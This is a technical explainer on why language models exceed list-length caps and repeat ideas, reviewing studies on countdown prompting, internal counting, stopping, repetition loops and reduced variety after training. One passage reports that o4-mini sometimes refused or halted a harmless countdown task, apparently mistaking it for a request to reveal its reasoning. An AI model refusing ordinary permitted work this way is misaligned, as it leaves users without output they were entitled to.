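This study did not test whether models keep to a list length, and Camassa and Shiller describe their set-up as artificial. Their follow-up tests suggest that full replies fared better because their wording varied from turn to turn. Lists of sub-topics also vary in wording, which should help, but if every earlier list has twelve items, the length does not vary.

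Even a single bad example may do harm. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), one corrupted example misled models that had to infer a rule from several examples. In *IHEval*, scores for following the system message's formatting rules fell from 79.6 to 68.9 and then to 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation conflicted with that message.

The example pipeline should therefore start a new conversation for every call. In a single conversation, a list of twelve items near the start could influence all the later lists among the 57 planned. Any sample lists in the prompt should stay within the cap of seven and differ in length, perhaps three, five and seven items, so that they do not encourage the model to produce seven items every time.

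### Counting down to the limit

Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, have the model write the count into its reply. For a five-word reply, their method works like this:

1. The model writes the marker `<5>`, followed by one word.
2. It writes the next lower marker and another word, and repeats this down to `<1>`.
3. After the word that follows `<1>`, it writes `<0>` and stops.
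4. A program removes the markers.

Before the last step, the reply might read `<5>Warm <4>water <3>makes <2>corals <1>bleach. <0>`. Each marker follows from the one before, so the model does not have to count the words it has written. The countdown also ends at `<0>` for every target length. The markers have to go down one word at a time, because larger steps would require the model to count the words in between. The prompt includes a correct example and several typical mistakes, such as two markers in a row.

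The table gives the share of GPT-4.1's replies that had exactly the right number of words.

| Task | Plain instruction | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 1 to 1,000 words | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| Article summary, same length as a reference summary | 30.4% | 96.0% |
| Article summary, 50 words | 18.1% | 85.8% |
| Questions from the MT-Bench-LI benchmark | 9.7% | 74.9% |
| LIFEBench benchmark, targets from 16 to 8,192 | 4.5% | 39.1% |

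The countdown helped GPT-4.1 in every version of the paper's results, but the size of the gain is uncertain because its figures conflict. The abstract reports a rise from below 30% to above 95% on MT-Bench-LI, which does not match the detailed results for that benchmark. The abstract's figures fit the first summary task much better, although another table gives 72.3% for the plain instruction on that task.

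On MT-Bench-LI, the method lowered the quality score that an AI judge gave GPT-4.1's answers from 4.84 to 4.06. When the model wrote a free draft first and then a countdown version in the same reply, the score rose to 5.33, and 66.9% of answers were exactly the requested length. Some models also had trouble with the countdown. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally refused or stopped after a few markers, possibly because the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning.

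A more serious problem for a pipeline is that the countdown can make the remaining errors larger. With the countdown, Qwen3-8B hit the exact length on MT-Bench-LI far more often (40.6% against 2.3%), but its average error grew from 23 words to 464. In the example pipeline, if the first call returned thirty items and every other list had seven, there would be 1,127 extra research calls, costing $563.50.

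Xie and Lee tested the method on English words and Chinese characters, not on list items. An adaptation for the example pipeline could read:

> Before each sub-topic, write a marker showing how many places are left, starting at [7] and going down by one. After the sub-topic marked [1], write [0] and stop. If you run out of distinct sub-topics sooner, write [0] straight away and stop.

The last sentence is needed because the original method produces an exact count. Without that sentence, a topic with four distinct parts would probably get three filler items. But the sentence may also weaken the method, because a jump from [4] to [0] breaks the regular sequence that the model is supposed to follow.

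Numbering the items from 1 to 7 is simpler than a countdown and also keeps the count visible, but "8." naturally follows the seventh item, whereas a countdown ends at zero. The gain may be smaller for lists than for words, since recent models already count short lists well.

### Which wordings work

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, searched for effective wordings automatically. They had one model make small changes to questions such as "How to cook an omelette?" to try to keep another model's answers within a word limit. A change succeeded if the answer had fewer than 50 words, though the model making the changes was not given this number. The system then summarised which kinds of change had worked for each of seven target models.

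Low, explicit numbers worked well, especially when the wording clearly applied them to the response. Words such as "brief" or "concise" often failed without a number or a structural limit such as a single paragraph. Limits that could refer to the question instead of the answer also failed. With o4-mini, a number close to the length it would have written anyway made little difference. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a limit worked less well when the same prompt change also altered the tone or audience.

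Other results reflect the test more than the wording. Limits of 100 or 200 words appear among the failures, but the test requires fewer than 50 words, so a model that obeys a 100-word limit by writing 90 still fails. The same problem affects minimums and the range of 50 to 75 words that did badly with GPT-5-mini. Ranges were among the successful strategies for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study gives no good reason to avoid them in general.

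Given these findings, "at most 7 numbered lines" is a promising instruction because the number is explicit, low, and well below the twelve items the model in the example produces.

The word "exactly" may also help. *BeLLMan* (2025) compared three wordings for summaries of 100 to 1,000 words with Gemma-3 27B, and "summarize in exactly N words" came closest to the target length. But "exactly 7" asks for a fixed count instead of a maximum, which encourages filler when a topic has only four parts. This wording makes sense only if the next stage needs exactly seven items.

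### What a prompt cannot guarantee

No prompt completely removes the chance that a call will return an eighth item. GPT-4.1's best result in the countdown table was 96%. A model that kept the cap that often would still fall well short of what the example pipeline needs, which is about 99.9% for 95% of its runs to have no violations.

Resending the same prompt helps less than one might expect. Vasileva generated five replies to each prompt and counted a success if any reply met every constraint. The improvement was about two-fifths of what five independent attempts would have produced, because models tended to fail in the same way each time.

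The rule against repeats works only within one list, so "overfishing" can still appear in two branches of the tree. The developer could add all existing topics to the prompt, but seeing dozens of items might itself encourage the model to write a longer reply.

Developers also can't find out whether a model will comply by asking it in advance. Camassa and Shiller asked models to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction 13.8% of the time but did so 93.1% of the time.

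## Why models lose count and fail to stop

To keep a cap of seven, a model has to end the list after the seventh sub-topic at the latest. Choosing correctly between ending and continuing after each item takes four steps:

1. The limit has to affect the computation at this point, which may be hundreds of tokens after the "7" in the prompt. A competing instruction or a sample list of ten items can outweigh it.
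2. The model's internal state has to reflect how many items the list already contains. That count can be wrong, or it can be a count of the wrong unit, such as bullets instead of sub-topics.
3. The model has to combine the count with the limit, so that seven items out of seven lead to a different result from six out of seven. Neighbouring numbers may be too similar internally for this to work reliably.
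4. The result has to make closing the list more probable than continuing it. A strong tendency to add another item can prevent this even if the first three steps succeed.

Step 1 is probably not the usual problem with short prompts, because the models in Kruthof's experiment could restate constraints that their proposals broke.

Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, describes the last step using a margin, the score of the stop token minus the highest score of any other token. Software that always picks the highest-scoring token ends the reply as soon as the margin rises above zero. Software that samples needs a much larger margin to stop reliably. If only the stop token and one other token are likely to be picked, a margin of *m* gives the stop token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)). A margin of 1.4 gives only about 80%, and 99.9% takes a margin of 6.9. A model can therefore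 score the stop token highest at the right point and still often produce too many items.

### Whether the count is there

Most of the research concerns step 2, and much of it uses a tool called a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results to estimate something, such as how many items a list contains. Researchers fit the weights on some prompts and test them on others. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

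Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven open-weight models the same 1,300 prompts, each with a bracketed list of 3 to 15 items, and asked for the number of items. They then fitted probes on 520 lists of common English words. The table shows the results for those 520 lists and the kind of error each model made in the main test.

| Model | Correct answers | Probe correct when the model was wrong | Typical error |
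|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 89% | Nearby even number for an odd count |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 85% | Nearby even number for an odd count |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 86% | Too high |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40% | 93% | Nearby even number for an odd count |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 90% | Nearby even number for an odd count |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | A few favourite numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 |
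| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 96% | Too low |

Accuracy can drop abruptly when a list grows by one item. In the main test, Qwen 2.5 32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. All seven models did better on random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item, so long or unusual items do not explain the failures.

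When the researchers shuffled the correct answers before fitting the probe, its accuracy fell to about 7%, so the high figures in the table are not an accident of the method. But a version fitted on lists of 3 to 10 items estimated about 10 for all longer lists and was never right about them, so the probe did not find a counter that works for lists of any length.

Further training made some of these errors more pronounced. Before instruction tuning, Qwen 2.5 32B was 47 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 or 14 common words than on lists of 11, 13 or 15. After instruction tuning, the gap was 77 points, and the 14B model's gap grew from 22 points to 53. OLMo's base model had no such gap, and its wrong answers tended to be small numbers. After preference training, its wrong answers moved towards one mid-sized number, and this shift was clearer in the final version. Ait Hou and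 colleagues looked for a cause in OLMo's training data but did not find one.

### Where the right number gets lost

If the model's internal state usually contains the count, the error must arise between that state and the answer. Two papers from May 2026 place the error at different points.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Three failed, answering 8, 14 and 8, although probes could still extract the correct count from their internal states. Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward blocks 85 to 93% of the way through the network. These blocks process each token's numbers separately.

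The paper says this block overwrites a correct count, which describes Llama 3.2 3B better than Llama 3.2 1B. In the 3B model, the correct answer, 10, was the leading number for two layers before a late block replaced it with 14. In the 1B model, the leading number was 12 just before the block and 8 just after it, so the block replaced one wrong answer with another. Switching the block off changed the wrong answer, so the block affects the count, but it may not be the only fault. Putting commas between the apples corrected the count in two of the three failing models.

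Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, looked instead at the final step, where a model uses a separate set of weights for each token to turn its internal state into that token's score. In models from three families, the direction that encoded the count was almost perpendicular to the weights for the digits, so changing the count had little direct effect on the digits' scores. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Garcia notes that the measured angles are indistinguishable from random ones.

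Retraining only the weights for nine digits raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when it could answer only with a digit, but the retrained model scored 0% when it could write freely. A small update to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, raised accuracy in free writing from 7.2% to between 94.5% and 97% across three versions trained only on this counting task. The fault therefore lies at least partly in how the network carries the count before the final step.

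*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) had six open-weight models count identical items. Some tests replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a sequence of a different length, and left the text unchanged. The models often continued from the other sequence's count, though the swap should have made little difference if they were recounting the text from the beginning. The total was exactly what continuing from that count would give in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B, and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. At least in these models, the running count seems to be stored largely in the internal states of the most recent items.

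The papers agree that models often have more information about the count than their answers show, and that the format of a list affects counting. They disagree about what keeps that information out of the answer, and the cause probably differs between models. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward block, they corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

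The count also becomes less accurate in long sequences. Dai and Fan found that beyond a certain length, no layer they probed held the exact count. The early layers still contained a rough signal that rose with the number of items, but in the last layer the estimate fell as the true count rose. A fault in the late layers can therefore explain a wrong answer for eleven items, but for a few hundred items the model may no longer hold the exact count.

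### How far current models can count

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, but Dai and Fan tested 205 models, at least 77 of them released in 2026. They showed each model a sequence such as "a, a, a", asked for the number of items, and made the sequence one item longer each time. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The first version of the paper, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, called this Stable Counting Capacity and measured it differently.

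Every model whose limit could be established eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually stayed close to 100% and then collapsed over a short range of counts. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 items and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. The table shows some models that can run with or without written reasoning.

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
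|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 41 | 51 |

Results from repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences in the table mean little. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is much larger, so a newer model does not necessarily count further.

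All of these capacities are far above seven, but a model may still miscount in other formats. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Llama 4 Maverick reached 55 with "a" and 5 with "aa". None of the eleven formats was a JSON list or had one item per line. Lists of different words can also be harder to count than rows of identical letters. Gemma 2 27B had a capacity of 21 in this test, yet it miscounted most lists of 3 to 15 common words in the earlier experiment. But recent Qwen models accurately counted lists of up to 20 items in *The Position Curse*.

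Writing sub-topics while keeping count might also be harder than counting alone. Dai and Fan tested this by giving two models a second task alongside the counting. Most of the second tasks had little more effect than a control task of similar length. The largest drop was in Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting capacity fell to 67% of normal while it followed a chain of references. It would still be able to count to about 60.

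If a recent frontier model exceeds a cap of seven, it is probably not because the model cannot count that far. Counting is a more plausible problem in the example pipeline's batch of 100 sub-topics, which needs exactly 100 labels, because 100 is slightly more than the measured counting capacity of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5. This is another reason to attach an ID to every label.

### Reporting a count and stopping at one

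Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that read a finished list and reported a number. To obey a cap, a model has to stop while writing its own list, and it never has to state the number. Ait Hou and colleagues say their study does not cover counting during generation.

Some of the faults may affect only how a model reports a number, not how it ends a list. A model that answers "12" for eleven items has chosen the wrong numeral, but ending a list requires a closing bracket or a stop token. Dai and Fan found that the part of the internal state that determines the reported count also determines the number a model writes when it copies or looks one up. This part appears to be used for writing numbers in general, and a model might not use it when ending a list. A model that reports every count correctly might still give too little probability to stopping.

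The most detailed account of a model keeping to a numerical limit concerns line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines all have the same maximum width. Before each word, the model has to work out whether the word still fits. The researchers found parts of the computation that correspond closely to the four steps:

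1. The model represents the maximum width, which it infers from the length of earlier lines.
2. It represents the number of characters in the current line.
3. Several attention heads (components that look up information at earlier positions) compare the two. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit, and together they give an estimate of the characters left.
4. Later components compare this estimate with the length of the likely next word. If the word does not fit, they raise the score of a line break and lower the score of the word.

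In one test, a line limited to 50 characters already contained 42, and the likely next word was "aluminum". When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of 42 with those of other counts, it changed whether the model broke the line. When they removed the character count, the model's predictions became much worse at line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere. This showed that the model was using the count, which a probe alone could not have shown. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the character count sharply increased line-breaking errors at every width tested.

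Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of characters in a line is approximate. Probes of an early layer were typically off by about five characters, and the representation became less precise as lines grew longer. This is often accurate enough for breaking lines, because a small error matters only when the next word barely fits or barely doesn't. With a cap on list items, an error of one is already a violation.

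A model also gets more help with line breaking than with a capped list. Text with fixed line widths is common in training data, and each earlier line is another example of the limit. A prompt with "at most 7" usually states the limit once and includes no finished list as an example. The line-break study shows that a language model can learn all four steps, but it doesn't show that the model performs them when listing sub-topics.

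### Counting what is left

A model could also combine the limit and the count into a single number, the amount left to write, and stop when that number reaches zero. Dräger found this in small recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence step by step and carries one internal state forward. The networks received eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times and then stop. A network with two copies left was in nearly the same state whether the instruction had been for three copies or four.

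To test whether this state controlled stopping, Dräger changed it between two copies to resemble a state with one fewer copy left. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network stopped exactly one copy early and made no other mistake. A second type of network learned the same task but used many rotating signals, which cancel each other out until they line up near the stopping point. Neither type is a transformer, the design used in almost all current language models, and Dräger notes that researchers still don't understand what makes models stop.

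Transformers show signs of something similar. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a linear probe can estimate how many tokens remain in a reply from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ordinary text, its error was 57 to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait" and began to revise its reasoning, the estimate jumped by more than 70 tokens on average. Pushing the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B in the probe's direction made its answers to maths problems longer, and pushing it the other way made them shorter.

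This estimate is much too rough to enforce a cap, and it is in tokens instead of items. It also became more accurate after the reply had begun, so the length is not completely fixed at the start. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) treats a successful prediction of reply length from the prompt alone as evidence of planning, but a probe may only be detecting the type of question. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives the example of a task in which longer inputs always need longer reasoning, so the length can be inferred from the input. It also found that internal states contained little information about upcoming reasoning steps.

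For lists, this leaves open whether a model chooses all seven sub-topics before it starts or picks them one at a time. Picking them one at a time would make overshoot easier to explain, because a broad topic such as coral reef decline still has several good candidates left by the seventh item, and each of them adds to the probability of continuing.

### When closing is the weak step

Some models run on for reasons unrelated to counting. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which a small model trained without a stop token could handle sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training data. The explanation was that learning to predict the stop token also teaches a model to track length and stay near the lengths it has seen. If so, when a model ends a list depends partly on how long such lists were in training, and an instruction like "at most 7" has to counteract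 that tendency when the training lists were longer.

Later training can weaken the stopping signal. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) examined a method that trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In Gemma 3, both models had the same two stop tokens, but the student mainly used the one that ends a text and the teacher mainly used the one that ends a conversational turn. Ordinary training with this mismatch made replies too long. Treating the two tokens as equivalent made them much shorter in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a common form of preference training lowered the probability of stopping after the point where the reference answer ended. These findings apply most directly to plain-text lists, because a JSON list ends with a bracket before the model reaches a stop token.

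*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare how much counting and stopping matter. The researchers rewarded four small models for replies close to a requested number of words and also trained them to count the words in their own replies. Together, the two kinds of training raised scores on length benchmarks by about 21 points. The best model trained with reinforcement learning but without the counting exercise scored only 4.6 points lower, so learning to count helped, but most of the improvement could be had by rewarding the right length directly.

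Of the studies here, *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) comes closest to testing whether models stop at a stated number of items. It had models imitate people taking a fluency test, which gives them one minute to name as many words as possible that start with a given letter. The prompt stated how many correct words the person had given, which averaged about 17. In 33 of 45 configurations, the models' lists were within 1.69 words of the right length on average. The other 12 produced too many words. GPT-4 Turbo was off by 57 words on average and o3 by 35, while Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet with reasoning were off by between three and four.

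In all 12 failures, the models produced too many items, which suggests a tendency to continue rather than lost count. But the models were also imitating a person under time pressure, so the test doesn't cleanly measure whether they obey a cap.

### Whether numbering and reasoning help

Numbering the items makes counting much easier. When Ait Hou and colleagues told models to number the items before giving the total, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B were right at least 98% of the time on lists of 10 to 15 items. OLMo 2 32B, the weakest model in their main comparison, was right 97% of the time on odd lengths and 100% on even ones. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) also found that models count text more accurately when they write out small steps than when they state the total directly.

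Numbering therefore largely handles step 2 when the model is writing the list itself. The model still has to compare the latest number with the limit and close the list. None of these experiments tested whether numbering helps with that, and the countdown method should have an advantage there.

Reasoning before the answer is less reliable. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. One likely cause is that identical items give the model nothing to attach a written number to. Sub-topics differ, so a model could draft a numbered list of them in its reasoning and copy only the first seven into its reply.

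Models that can reason don't always use their reasoning this way. R1-Distill Qwen 32B, which learned from a reasoning model's output, still gave even numbers for odd-length lists. OpenAI's o3 reasons before every answer, yet it was among the worst overproducers in the fluency test. Reasoning also cannot help if the model reaches the right conclusion and then ignores it, as Qwen3.5-9B usually did when it padded a list.

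## Why the extra items are often near-duplicates

A strong tendency to continue can explain why a list runs past seven items, but not why the extra items repeat earlier ones. The topic may have fewer distinct ideas than the list has items. Repetition already in the text also makes further repetition more likely, and training narrows the range of ideas a model produces. These causes can all affect the same list, but they have different signs and need different remedies.

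### When the ideas run out

Suppose a topic has *k* distinct ideas and a program draws *n* items at random, with every idea equally likely on each draw. One draw misses a given idea with probability 1 − 1/*k*, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*. The average number of distinct ideas drawn is therefore *k*(1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*n*).

Thirty draws from ten ideas yield, on average, 9.6 distinct ideas and about 20 repeats. The first ten draws yield 6.5 distinct ideas, the next ten add 2.3, and the last ten add only 0.8.

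Real ideas are not equally likely. "Ocean warming" will come up far more often than "noise from shipping" when a model lists threats to coral reefs. If idea *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average number of distinct ideas is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over all the ideas. Unequal probabilities always lower the total:

| Probabilities of the ten ideas | 7 draws | 12 draws | 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
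| 10% each | 5.2 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| One at 55%, nine at 5% | 3.7 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| One at 91%, nine at 1% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

These figures describe separate calls better than a single list, because within a list the model receives every earlier item as input, so the items are not independent draws. A model that avoided repeats for as long as possible would list all ten ideas in its first ten lines. If it continued to thirty lines, the other twenty would still have to be repeats, inventions or filler.

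Experiments with large numbers of generated ideas show the same levelling off. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), only about 200 of 4,000 generated research ideas were not duplicates, and the share of new ideas kept falling from batch to batch. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) estimates the total number of unique ideas from how many have been generated so far and how many of those are unique. The estimate covers only the ideas that a particular prompting technique can reach, not every possible idea on the subject.

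A model can therefore run out of new ideas before it has covered the subject. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared 200 human ideas with pools of AI ideas, measuring the distance in meaning between them. As the pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance from a human idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the human idea hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

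### How repetition feeds itself

Part of the mechanism behind repetition is a type of attention head called an *induction head*, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as completing patterns from earlier text. Suppose a list already contains "rising sea temperatures" and the model has just written "rising sea" again:

1. The head looks back for earlier tokens that match the current one, "sea".
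2. It attends to the token that came next, "temperatures".
3. It raises the probability of "temperatures" at the current position.
4. If the software picks that token, the text contains the phrase twice, which strengthens the pattern for the next item.

Early studies measured how quickly this builds up. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect was usually stronger for sentences that were more probable at the start. If this carries over to lists, a model's most typical ideas are also the most likely to be repeated. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that some of the neurons involved in repetition are in the same layers as induction heads, which suggests they work together.

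Later work suggests that repetition has more than one mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared cases where Pythia models, an older open-weight family, produced the same repeated text either by themselves after a human-written sentence or after a prompt that already contained the sequence twice. The probability of repeating rose with each cycle in both cases. Confidence was high from the start when the repetition arose by itself, and many attention heads contributed. When the prompt supplied the copies, confidence started low and some heads counteracted the repetition.

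Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured the build-up in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They repeated sentences, list items and pieces of code up to 200 times and recorded the probability of another copy. By the end, the typical token in a repeated sentence had a probability of at least 99.7% in every model.

The sampling software can then remove the small remaining chance of breaking the repetition. A common setting, top-p 0.9, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 90% and discards the rest. Once the repeating token reaches 90%, it is the only one left. For half of the sentences, every token had reached this point after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

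Repetition is worst in lists and other structured formats. With default settings, structured prompts led to loops in 21% of replies from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0% and 7% for prose. Duplicates made up 28% and 23% of the items in the structured replies. Sampling from all tokens at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, cut these shares to 19% and 9%, but Llama then produced only 47% of the requested items, down from 66%. Samplers that penalise repeated phrases also reduced duplicates, but the ones in this study check for identical wording, so they would not penalise "rising sea temperatures" as a repeat of "ocean warming".

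Most of this research concerns word-for-word copying, while the coral list repeats its ideas in new words. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that got stuck on long calculations and logic puzzles. Before the models began repeating whole statements word for word, they kept returning to the same few internal states while varying the wording of their sentences. A list of reworded items could be an early stage of the same process, though the experiment did not include lists of ideas.

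Severe loops are now mainly a problem of smaller reasoning models. On puzzles that Duan and colleagues chose because they cause loops, one 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got stuck repeating statements 45% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at most 0.3% of the time. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also found little looping in several instruction-tuned models. Runaway copying is therefore not the most likely explanation when a strong commercial model returns a few reworded items in a list of twelve. It is a much better explanation for the 41 identical "Volans" entries from Gemma 4 E2B.

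Researchers still disagree about why language models repeat themselves. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), some blame repetition in the training text and others blame copying mechanisms inside the trained network. The two explanations overlap, because repeated training text also affects how the network forms induction heads, which are one such mechanism.

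### How training narrows the range of ideas

A model can also return to the same few ideas even when its input contains no earlier items. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, such as requests for stories, slogans or ideas. They had more than 70 models answer each of 100 selected questions 50 times in separate calls, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning.

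For the 25 models the paper reports in detail, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That gap overstates the problem, because answers to the same question share a subject and should be somewhat similar. Jiang and colleagues warn that the random pairs are only a guide to the scale. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped a little, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

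Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two visible clusters, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Sending the coral prompt to several models may therefore add less variety in sub-topics than a developer expects.

Newer models do not necessarily produce more varied ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the first ideas of groups of ten people with those of ten simulated participants. The people's ideas covered more categories, and the gap roughly doubled when the researchers repeated the test with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

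One likely cause is that people prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour replies that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. In preference training, this could work as follows:

1. Annotators compare two good answers and more often choose the familiar one.
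2. The reward model learns to give familiar answers a higher score.
3. Training moves probability from unusual answers to familiar ones.

More data would not solve this, because even a reward model that matched the annotators' preferences perfectly would include the bias. If training raised the probability of one idea in the earlier table from 55% to 91%, thirty separate calls would produce 3.3 distinct ideas on average instead of 8.1.

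Replacing human annotators with AI judges may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges preferred text they could easily predict. Its main finding is that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favoured predictable writing when judging.

Training examples can also narrow the output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that researchers traced a model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

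Studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety the most. The same paper cites work by Liu in which training on example responses preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a loss at both stages. They asked models to pick options at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and compared repeated answers with those probabilities. Their error score is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. In OLMo 2, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training, and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning in which programs check the answers.

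Both results may hold, because picking options at random is a different task from answering questions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found that training on examples can make output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. There is good evidence that models lose some variety over the full course of training, but how much they lose, and when, differs between models.

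### Telling the causes apart

A developer can look for signs of each cause in the output. The signs below follow from how the causes work, but the studies above did not test whether they reliably identify the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The ideas have run out | New ideas come first and repeats gather at the end | Ask for a shorter list and see whether the repeats disappear |
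| Repetition feeds itself | Repeats come in runs and grow more alike in wording | Delete the repeated items and let the model continue from there |
| Training has narrowed the range | The same ideas lead the list in separate calls, and often in other models | Reword the prompt and see whether new ideas appear |

In the coral list, items 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 each reword the item before it. The last two items, coastal construction and outbreaks of crown-of-thorns starfish, are both new, so the model had not run out of ideas when it began repeating them. Seven good sub-topics followed by five rewordings would have suggested that it had. The regular alternation looks more like a pattern that started with the second item and then continued.

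Narrow training is hard to detect from a single list, because seven distinct sub-topics can look varied even if every call for the same topic returns the same seven.

### One list, or one item per call

A developer could control the count completely by making seven calls that each ask for one sub-topic. But each call would choose separately from a narrow range, so the sub-topics could repeat, whereas a model writing a list can take its earlier items into account.

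Jang and colleagues measured how much difference this makes by asking GPT-4o for random picks, either one per call or several in a list. The table shows the error score for different list lengths.

| Target | 1 item | 2 items | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, equally likely | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fair coin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
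| Two options, 70% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Five options, unequal | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The model gave nearly the same answer every time with single calls, but lists of five or more came much closer to the target. Lists of 20 also worked in five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with errors of 0.05 or less.

However, when the researchers repeated a list request ten times, the items came back in almost the same order each time, so they were not random draws. Asking for a second list may therefore add few new ideas.

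*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability on 448 problems, such as drawing a number from a named distribution or giving a possible output of a program that uses random numbers. The researchers collected 100 answers per problem and used a statistical test to check whether they could plausibly have come from the true distribution. With one answer per call, the best model, Nemotron-3 Super 120B, passed on 33% of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 98% when the test used only two answers, but on 5% when it used all 100.

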